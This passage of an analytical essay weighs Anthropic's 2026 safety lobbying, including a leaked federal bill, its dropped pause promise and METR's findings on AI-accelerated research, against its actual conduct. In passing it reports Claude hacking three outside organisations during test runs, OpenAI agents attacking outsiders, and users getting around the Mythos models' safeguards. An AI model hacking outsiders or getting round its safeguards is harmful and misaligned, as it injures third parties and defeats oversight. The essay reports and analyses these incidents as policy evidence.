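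The idea came back as preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Trump signed an order against state AI rules that December, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress to override those it considered too burdensome, as AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported. Opposing the freeze put Anthropic at odds with the administration and exposed it to state laws that its competitors hoped to avoid. But Amodei was defending fairly light state laws, which he said in the same essay should focus narrowly on transparency and not be "overly prescriptive or burdensome."

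SB 53, California's AI disclosure law, required large developers to publish safety policies and risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments with the state in confidence and protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. In September 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to endorse it, saying that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington acted. OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they joined certain federal or European arrangements. Anthropic's endorsement was consistent with its public statements at the time. It also took little sacrifice, because the company already did most of what the law required.

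State AI legislation has since centered on safety plans of this sort. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same focus on adopting and publishing them in New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Anthropic's record on the RAISE Act is worse. When the state legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Clark complained that it could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations and called this "a real risk to smaller companies." He could fairly have objected to the size of the fines, but the bill didn't cover the smaller companies he said were at risk. It applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote it, replied that an army of lobbyists was spreading the same falsehood about start-ups.

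Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December that was closer to SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of it. In June 2026 Amodei listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. That may be true of the final version, but he gave no indication that his co-founder had attacked the bill a year earlier.

### The promise of June 2026

Amodei's June essay marked the return to tougher proposals. He wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve before they carry passengers. He argued that models should undergo tests and audits, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards. He also promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals.

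Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted version would publish a review of it.

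The framework also addresses "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government could license and rate evaluators, and assign the best ones to developers at random. An agency could then fine a company or bar it from releasing further models. Grounds would include a significant risk of catastrophe, a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or an evaluator who didn't get enough time and access. To guard against abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go through a court.

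Anthropic said Congress should override state law only narrowly, and only with a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a shorter summary on the company's website, says the blocking power should go "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress."

Even this framework was weaker than state law in places. It gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, compared with 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. A federal law that adopted the whole framework and displaced state reporting rules would therefore have slowed reporting in New York.

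### The draft that leaked

On 16 October 2026, Politico published the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would require developers to test their models, disclose the results and hire independent evaluators. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and notify it of any imminent danger within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

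Blocking a model would be hard. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that these conditions exclude harms such as AI-powered fraud, as well as anything that might kill only a few people.

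The department would then have to persuade a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of not issuing an order.

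Suppose evaluators think that a model has a 5% chance, over the next year, of helping someone release a virus that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 500 deaths, ten times the number in the draft. But a judge could easily decide that this risk isn't imminent, and the model would stay on sale. The draft would require the government to show that a model was about to cause a disaster, whereas an aircraft maker has to show that its plane is safe before anyone flies in it.

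According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That would displace most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. States, their courts and every federal agency except Commerce would lose the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risks. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

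Many critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes an early version, which would make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and fine violators up to $1 million a day. Anthropic's draft had no licensing and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome inspections.

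Anthropic's critics were comparing its draft with the FRONTIER Act, a compromise that some of them already disliked. The Act's early version would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called that version the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it preempted state laws so broadly.

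They disagreed about how bad the draft was. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic some credit for proposing more than other frontier developers had. He liked the draft's rules on auditors' access to information, and Hashim thought its security provisions improved on the FRONTIER Act. Calvin was "viscerally angry." Bores, whose own law the draft would largely displace, argued that it did not meet the June framework's condition for overriding the states. Mowshowitz collected these reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* and added that Anthropic seemed to fear rules against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone.

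Anthropic had some reason for that fear. CNA noted that in June the federal government had forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock acknowledged that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. This explains the court hearing and the limits on Commerce, but not why California courts should lose a power they already have.

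### Cimino's reply

Cimino, Anthropic's chief federal lobbyist, answered within days in a long post that thezvi, as Mowshowitz calls himself online, reprinted with objections.

On preemption, Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that only a very strong federal standard could justify overriding state law. He argued that national rules make sense for disclosure and incident reporting, and that the draft preserved whistleblower laws and companies' liability under state common law. But he agreed to revise the wording to "better match the intentions" of the June framework, so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut a model down. He also pointed out that some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law unless it restrains regulation somewhere.

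He said a court should be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as it can act quickly over dangerous workplaces, but that such a large power needs a safeguard against abuse. He accepted that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody uses the power. thezvi replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards. The June framework had itself suggested using temporary orders against imminent catastrophes and letting the orders lapse if a court didn't uphold them.

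Cimino responded that the thresholds came straight from California law, though he thought it was probably time to look at them again. The numbers do come from that law, SB 53, but it uses them to define the risks that a company must assess and write about. The draft adds the word "imminent" and uses them to decide when the government may act.

Cimino also said that the draft did not affect the government's other national security powers. That claim is hard to reconcile with a clause forbidding any other department or official to suspend a model. If Anthropic wants to preserve those powers, it should say so in the draft.

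The charge of saying one thing and lobbying for another holds for parts of the draft. It doesn't hold for going through a court, which was one of the options Anthropic had published in June. But the draft dropped the other grounds for blocking a model, such as an evaluator not having enough access, and it dropped any licensing of evaluators. Most importantly, Anthropic had said that Congress shouldn't override the states for anything weaker than its framework, and then offered Congress a weaker draft that overrode them. Cimino more or less conceded this by promising to bring the wording closer to the framework.

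People usually open a negotiation by asking for more than they expect to get. So even if the draft was only an opening offer, as his defenders could argue, a company that wanted strong federal rules had little reason to propose something weaker than a bill that members of both parties had already introduced. Cimino's remark about reluctant members of Congress suggests that Anthropic may have thought nothing stronger could pass, and so compromised before negotiations began.

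The draft does little to support the theory that Anthropic wants rules that hurt competitors. A careful company trying to burden careless ones would insist on strict auditors for everyone. Letting evaluators certify themselves would help a careless developer at least as much as Anthropic. The draft looks more like the work of a company that wants to limit any government's power over it.

### The five principles of November

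Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government or authorised outsiders would test and audit models. Every developer would have to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do. Developers would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the agency in charge could extend the wait. Finally, the authorities could halt the training or release of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities.

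| | June framework | Leaked draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks models | Independent evaluators, whom the government might license and assign | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government or authorised testers, plus evaluators inside the company |
| Grounds for blocking | Significant risk of catastrophe, or inadequate evaluation | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities |
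| State law | Yields only to a federal law as strong as the framework | Yields on disclosure, evaluation, incident reporting and suspending models | Can go further than federal law in most areas |

Amodei now wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for state law, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points. But he doubted that the testing and reporting requirements would have much force unless somebody worked out who would judge the results.

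Anthropic may have written the November essay as a correction because it got caught, or because it was still developing ideas about pace that go back to Amodei's September essay. Cimino had said in October that those ideas were too new for Anthropic to have turned them into legal language. Both explanations may be partly right. The next text that Anthropic gives Congress will be better evidence than either essay. If it drops the preemption of state safety laws and gives evaluators real standing, the October draft will look like a bad mistake; otherwise, the November principles will look like they were meant for public consumption.

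### What the companies signed in September

On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the 308-word accord, as summarised by the newsletter AI Central, each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, give an internal team the power to verify its safety controls, submit to an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no deadlines, names no auditors and has no penalties.

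In the three weeks before it, the talk had been much bolder. Amodei's three-step plan had called for embedded evaluators and common limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

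The accord sets no limit on pace, and an outside auditor may see far less than an evaluator who works in the building. AI Central concluded that the accord requires less than any of the signers had publicly demanded. That is correct for Amodei and at least partly correct for Altman. It is harder to support for Musk, who committed himself to very little in his three words, or for Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, for whom AI Central cites no particular demand.

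Signing a weak promise doesn't contradict asking for a strong law, unless the promise replaces the law. In September, Amodei wrote that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislation was on its way, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, Amodei cited the accord as support for evaluators across the industry, then asked for binding rules.

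AI Central suspects that the signers eventually want the accord to become law. The accord says that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". The signers already do most of what it describes, so smaller developers would bear most of the cost of such a law if it covered them, but the accord leaves open whom a law would cover. The more immediate risk is that Congress treats the accord as a reason to do nothing.

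### Money, and the lobbying nobody sees

Companies also try to influence the law by influencing who gets elected. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones. An opposing group, Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman have financed, raised $125 million in 2025 and campaigns for a single light national standard instead of state rules. When Bores ran for Congress, Leading the Future chose him as its first target, while the network around Public First Action spent money to support him.

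Anthropic was therefore paying to defend politicians like Bores a few months before it circulated a draft that would have displaced his law. The donation still counts in its favour, because it went to the side that wants more regulation and antagonised people with influence in the White House. But $20 million is less than 0.1% of the $30 billion Anthropic raised from investors that same month, so the size of the gift is weak evidence of how much the company was willing to sacrifice.

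Anthropic's ordinary lobbying has grown too. Mother Jones reported that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 over the past year promoting policies in California that favour data centres. Federal disclosure forms list the sums and general subjects but not what lobbyists asked for in meetings, so they aren't enough to compare a company's lobbying with its public statements.

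The comparison covers a small and unrepresentative part of what companies do. Anthropic's draft became public because somebody leaked it, and critics could call it a retreat only because the company had published a detailed framework four months earlier. When a developer says little in public, critics have nothing to compare its lobbying with. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including audits and tests for severe risks, depend on methods that don't exist yet. But comparing OpenAI's public statements with its lobbying also requires seeing what its lobbyists give to congressional offices.

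## Comparing Anthropic's conduct with its warnings

Essays and draft bills cost a company very little. Its decisions about what to buy, delay or refuse to sell cost more, so they are better evidence of what its leaders believe. Economists call an act a costly signal if it is so expensive that only someone with a particular motive would be likely to do it. A ten-year guarantee on a car is an example, since a company that built bad cars would lose a lot of money on repairs.

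A calculation with invented percentages shows how much we can learn from such an act. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sincere about safety or purely commercial, and it delays a product. Suppose also that 80% of sincere companies would do the same in its place, and 40% of commercial ones. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 120 would delay, and 80 of those would be sincere. The delay therefore raises the chance that this company is sincere from 50% to 67%.

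| Act | Sincere companies that would do it | Commercial companies that would do it | Chance of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing an essay about the risks | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Delaying a product | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Giving up a large contract | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Dropping a safety promise | 50% | 90% | 36% |

The last column depends on how differently sincere and commercial companies behave, not on how much money they lose. Most sincere companies wouldn't give up the contract, but hardly any commercial ones would, so giving it up is strong evidence of sincerity. If the two decisions were independent, a company that delayed a product and then dropped a promise would be back at 53%.

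Nobody knows the true percentages for Anthropic. But we can look at what each act cost and what it earned, because a commercial company would also choose a profitable act. Where rivals faced the same choice, their behaviour gives a rough idea of what a commercial company does.

### The critics' list

Nathan Calvin's nine items cover the past year, and thezvi summarised how Amodei's reply dealt with each of them.

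| What Calvin listed | How Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| An in-house team to design chips; $500 billion of computing deals; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for a slowdown |
| Dropping the promise to pause; adding a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on using models inside the company | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
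| A letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

The answer about ordinary business is incomplete. Those projects began before September 2026, but Anthropic had been warning about this danger for much longer. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) traces the history back to 2023, when the company wrote that using advanced AI in AI research could make catastrophic risks arrive faster. That year, a leaked presentation showed it pitching investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching." The phrase might describe something fairly tame, such as training one model on another's feedback. Still, Anthropic can't say that it took up automated AI research before anyone there had considered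 the danger.

Amodei's concessions matter more than his defence of the chip team. He told Calvin that some of the examples were mistakes and took responsibility for them, though thezvi interpreted him as also saying that the right number of mistakes isn't zero.

Anthropic's letter to Congress is the most awkward case. On 30 July the company announced that it had gone through 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In the letter, Anthropic blamed "the misconfiguration" of the tests and not misaligned goals, though it later backed away from this explanation. Yet when OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, Amodei treated it as a warning for the whole industry. He wrote in September that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment "could have caused catastrophic damage",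 as quoted in Day (2026), *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. A company that asks the public to take such events seriously should be especially slow to explain away its own, though the incidents may really have differed.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models grow more dangerous. Under the original version, Anthropic was supposed to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them.

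Anthropic dropped a smaller promise first. In 2023 it had said it would define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the ASL-4 definition wasn't finished. The company had described the abilities that would require ASL-4, but not the tests that would give early warning of them. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and cited an October 2024 revision.

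On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Duffy and Eadicicco report the company's reasons in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. Anthropic said that the world might become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on. It also said that it had hoped other developers would adopt similar policies, but this hadn't gone as planned, and that Washington had turned against regulation. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models."

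In place of the pause, the company promised to set public goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and grade its own progress on them, and to publish regular risk reports with some outside review. An appendix on competitors in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a conditional version of the old promise. If Anthropic is well ahead, it should delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.

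Kaplan's reasoning follows from the premises Anthropic started with, and the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Saying openly that it wouldn't pause alone was more honest than leaving in place a promise it no longer meant to keep. But rivals were already racing when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop is only needed when a company would lose something by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew this one when it had more to lose. It also gave up the influence that a lasting commitment has on rivals in the race models.

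Anthropic then revised the policy four more times by 8 July. Frequent revisions don't necessarily weaken the rules, but they make it hard for outsiders to know which rules will still apply once a dangerous model exists.

METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the part of the first risk report under the new system that covered AI doing AI research. It judged that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic's case rested partly on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the chance of a large speed-up in research long before AI could do the research alone, and six months later METR found such a speed-up.

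### Buying computers and automating research

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing over the next decade, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). It must pay about 80% of its contractual obligations whether or not it uses what it bought. The largest share, $161 billion, is for equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom. Google and Amazon, which both own part of Anthropic, come next with about $110 billion each. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* later put the total nearer $800 billion, based on the public share filing. The five biggest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice what Anthropic was earning in the second quarter of 2026.

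Critics treat these contracts as proof that Anthropic never meant to slow down. The contracts show that it expects to grow enormously, but the same chips can train more powerful models or run existing ones for customers. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing power than it has, so it could train fewer new models and still use the chips. It must find a great deal of revenue to meet the contracts, but that doesn't quite commit it to racing, although customers may leave if a rival's models become better.

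How the company divides its computing power is more revealing, because it makes that choice every day. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on computing, and Tom's Hardware calculated that at least 66% of that went to training, research and internal use of Claude. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion and brought in $16.3 billion, so losses on existing models were not Anthropic's reason for training new ones.

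Claude also does more and more of the research. According to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's June essay, Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's systems in May 2026, up from single digits before early 2025. By the time of the share filing, the figure was over 90%. Writing code is only one part of research, so these figures do not mean that Claude is building itself. If writing code took half of a project's time and Claude made it instant, the project would go only twice as fast.

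METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, looking at internal data, unreleased models and interviews. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. These figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

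Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they mainly use Claude as an assistant and that it doesn't yet run the research by itself. In informal polls, they also said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

METR's report is seriously limited because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason, but withholding the evidence also protects a trade secret.

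Giving METR access looks like a costly signal, since the report embarrassed Anthropic two weeks before its shares went on sale. But a company whose product is improving twice as fast as before is an attractive investment, so it's hard to say whether the report cost Anthropic anything.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration due to AI, and the company warned investors that it might soon meet it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought it already had. Before February, training was supposed to stop if Anthropic found that its models had become too capable for its safeguards, but now the company decides how to respond.

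### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei told Calvin that the safety measures that had cost Anthropic money in the past year "far outweigh" the items on the critics' list. Amodei's list includes the company's support for SB 53 and export controls, and four other entries that are easier to assess.

The dispute with the Pentagon is the strongest evidence that Anthropic acts on its warnings. Early in 2026 Anthropic had a $200 million military contract and refused to let the military use Claude for AI-controlled weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In the last week of February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to drop the limits or face what Duffy and Eadicicco called "effectively a government blacklist." Amodei didn't give way. Trump told the federal government to phase out Anthropic's products over six months, and Hegseth went further by declaring the company a supply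 chain risk. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract that evening, as thezvi recounts in *AI #158*.

The contract was worth less than 5% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but being blacklisted could have cost the company far more. Hegseth had threatened the blacklist in advance, so Amodei knew the risk when he refused. Few purely commercial companies would have taken it. A judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but Amodei couldn't have counted on that in February.

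Some observers think the fight was unnecessary. Semafor's *Anthropic takes the path of most resistance* argued that a compromise was possible, since the military has no legal authority for the surveillance that Anthropic feared. thezvi also thought that the two sides wanted nearly the same thing. Anthropic also benefited from the fight, because AI researchers applauded and it needs to hire them. Even so, the episode is good evidence that its leaders will make sacrifices for a principle. It is weaker evidence that they would make sacrifices to slow down AI, since the dispute concerned weapons and surveillance. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week.

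Anthropic's biological safeguards lose it business every day. It tries to block almost every request that could help someone build a biological weapon, so it also turns away many scientists with harmless questions. To illustrate with invented numbers, if Claude got a million biology questions a day and ten were dangerous, a filter that stopped 99% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the harmless ones would block about 10,000 harmless questions a day. Amodei wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and that competitors advertise looser ones.

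Those competitors make the filters a more convincing signal. Even a purely commercial AI company would want some filter, because it would be ruined if its model helped to cause an epidemic. But rivals run the same risk and, if Amodei is right about them, chose to annoy fewer customers. He gives no figure for sales lost because of the filters.

The limited release of the Mythos models is harder to judge. Anthropic had models of this class in February and at first offered them only to selected partners, who used them to find and fix security holes before attackers could. It made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks Anthropic lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

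Holding the model back may have cost Anthropic less than that. A company short of computing power can't serve every customer anyway, so withholding one model leaves more capacity for the others. The wait also earned Anthropic some goodwill in Washington. By April, *AI #165* (thezvi) was crediting Mythos with helping to mend relations with the White House. The goodwill didn't last. After the June release, users got around the safeguards, and the government imposed export controls on the models. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) called the sequence of warning, withholding, releasing and being shut down a "crisis of its own making." But months of warning let many companies secure their systems before the release, and a purely commercial developer would probably have sold the model sooner.

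The refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, including those operating through other countries, is the weakest of the four. Someone who wanted to win a race against China, and had no particular fear of AI, would happily refuse too. The policy cost Anthropic sales, and Amodei believes that no other frontier developer does the same, but it also won favour with politicians. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* reported that when Amodei was trying to reassure Trump in October 2025, he stressed that Anthropic did no business with firms linked to the Chinese state.

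Nearly all of these costs are Amodei's own estimates, and he has a strong incentive to make them large. An outsider would need sales figures to check them.

### September's essay as a test

Both lists are selective. *We Must Pace the Frontier* allows a better test, because anyone could watch what Anthropic did after Amodei published it on 12 September 2026. Two of its three steps, coordination among democracies and coordination with China, needed other people's agreement. Anthropic could take the third step, admitting embedded evaluators, by itself, and Amodei committed the company to doing so. Anthropic could also slow its own work.

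Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators, who had begun work by the time of Amodei's November essay. METR's report on the speed-up shouldn't count towards this, since McCandlish said it was a separate project that began much earlier.

Anthropic showed much less sign of slowing down. It released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in September. It also finished training an unreleased model, which METR calls Model 4, in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Fable 5.2 followed at a price 20% below Fable 5.1's (Willison, 2026). A lower price brings in customers and puts pressure on rivals, though it doesn't make AI more capable. The share sale took place on 19 November, when the company's valuation briefly reached $2 trillion.

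Defenders can fairly say that big training runs take months to plan, that the September models were already on their way, and that a company can't change course in two weeks. On that view, Anthropic should be judged mainly by what it did about the next model.

Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security by then. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build the next one. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, with over 100 more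 to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The delay is the most convincing part, because Anthropic acted alone, without an incident forcing it to, nine months after saying that pausing alone made no sense. Amodei called the company's delays in launching models "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors didn't seem to mind, since the shares rose about 10% that day, though one day's trading is weak evidence. He also announced the delay eleven days after the share sale, too late to affect how much the company raised.

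The 14-day wait is much weaker than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Suppose a new model speeds up research by 20% compared with the previous one. Researchers can keep using the older model while they wait, so they lose 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days' worth of work. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would lose 12 to 18 days' worth. Judging by METR's list, Anthropic seems to have been finishing a new internal model about every six weeks, so the next model would often arrive before a 60-day wait ended. A two-week wait gives the evaluators time to examine the model but barely slows research. Amodei said that the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

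Anthropic can consistently do 14 days alone while asking for 60 from everyone, just as a taxpayer can pay the current tax while supporting a higher one. But the 14 days do show how much the company will slow down without a law.

Several politicians found this inadequate. After the September essay, Congressman Ro Khanna asked Amodei to state his probability of doom and called for a ban on self-improving AI, and Congressman Ted Lieu asked whether Anthropic would certify that it can turn its models off. ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) collected their messages. Congressman Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, responded to the November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* was sympathetic to the critics but granted that Amodei's proposal had more detail and more explicit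 limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

METR's measurements stop in October, so they can't show whether the new steps have slowed Anthropic down. If METR repeats them in 2027 and finds that progress is still at least twice the old pace, the November announcement will look insignificant.

### Whether rivals followed

Anthropic's defence depends on more than its own conduct. The race to the top is supposed to make other companies safer too.

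| Anthropic's practice | What rivals did |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy with thresholds for dangerous abilities | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others published their own |
| Embedded evaluators | OpenAI promised the same within hours |
| Promising to pause if safeguards fell short | They raced on, by Anthropic's account, and it dropped the promise |
| Strict biological filters | Some advertise looser ones |
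| Refusing Chinese-controlled customers | None has followed, as far as Amodei knows |
| Limits on military use | OpenAI signed a contract the day Anthropic was blacklisted |

Rivals copied the practices that cost little, such as publishing a policy to keep recruits happy, and mostly ignored the ones that lose customers, such as turning away biologists. This is roughly what one would expect if the strategy works through market pressure, because a rival will match a practice only if doing so hurts its business less than losing staff or sales would.

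Anthropic's assessment has shifted. In February it said it had hoped its policy would start a race to the top, and suggested that this hadn't happened. In November, Amodei wrote that the market forces behind such a race are "in fact very strong" and that the company's record validates its overall strategy. In February the company was giving up on the most demanding practice, so the two statements could both be true if Amodei had less demanding ones in mind.

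The better the race to the top works, the less Anthropic's good conduct reveals about its sincerity. If careful behaviour attracts staff and customers, as Amodei says it does, a purely commercial company would behave carefully too.

Even where rivals did follow, they may have had other reasons. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that regulation could also explain similar safety policies at other companies. OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September, sixteen days after Amodei called for a slowdown, but it did so because its own researchers had raised concerns, and it might have done the same without Amodei's essay. The closest thing to public evidence of the essay's influence is Altman's promise on evaluators, which he made in direct response to it. But he also said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

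Settling the matter would require comparing the world with one in which nobody founded Anthropic in 2021. Nobody can observe how careful OpenAI and Google would have been without a rival known for safety, or how fast they would have moved with one fewer strong competitor. METR's figures don't help, because they compare Anthropic with its own past. Testing Tegmark's claim that Anthropic is "the most guilty" of all the companies would require the same measurements from the others.

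Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 may be the closest thing to an experiment on whether it influences its rivals. If they weaken their own safety policies in response, that will be decent evidence that it does, and that its influence can make them less careful as well as more careful.

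## Applying the same test to OpenAI, Musk and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's rivals also warn about AI while building it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has changed his position more sharply than Amodei has. Altman asked Congress for strict controls in 2023 and light ones in 2025, then supported outside oversight again in 2026.

### Altman's changes of position

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence. Six days later he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in a post on the company's website. They wanted an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites. They also suggested that the leading developers agree to cap how fast frontier AI improves each year.

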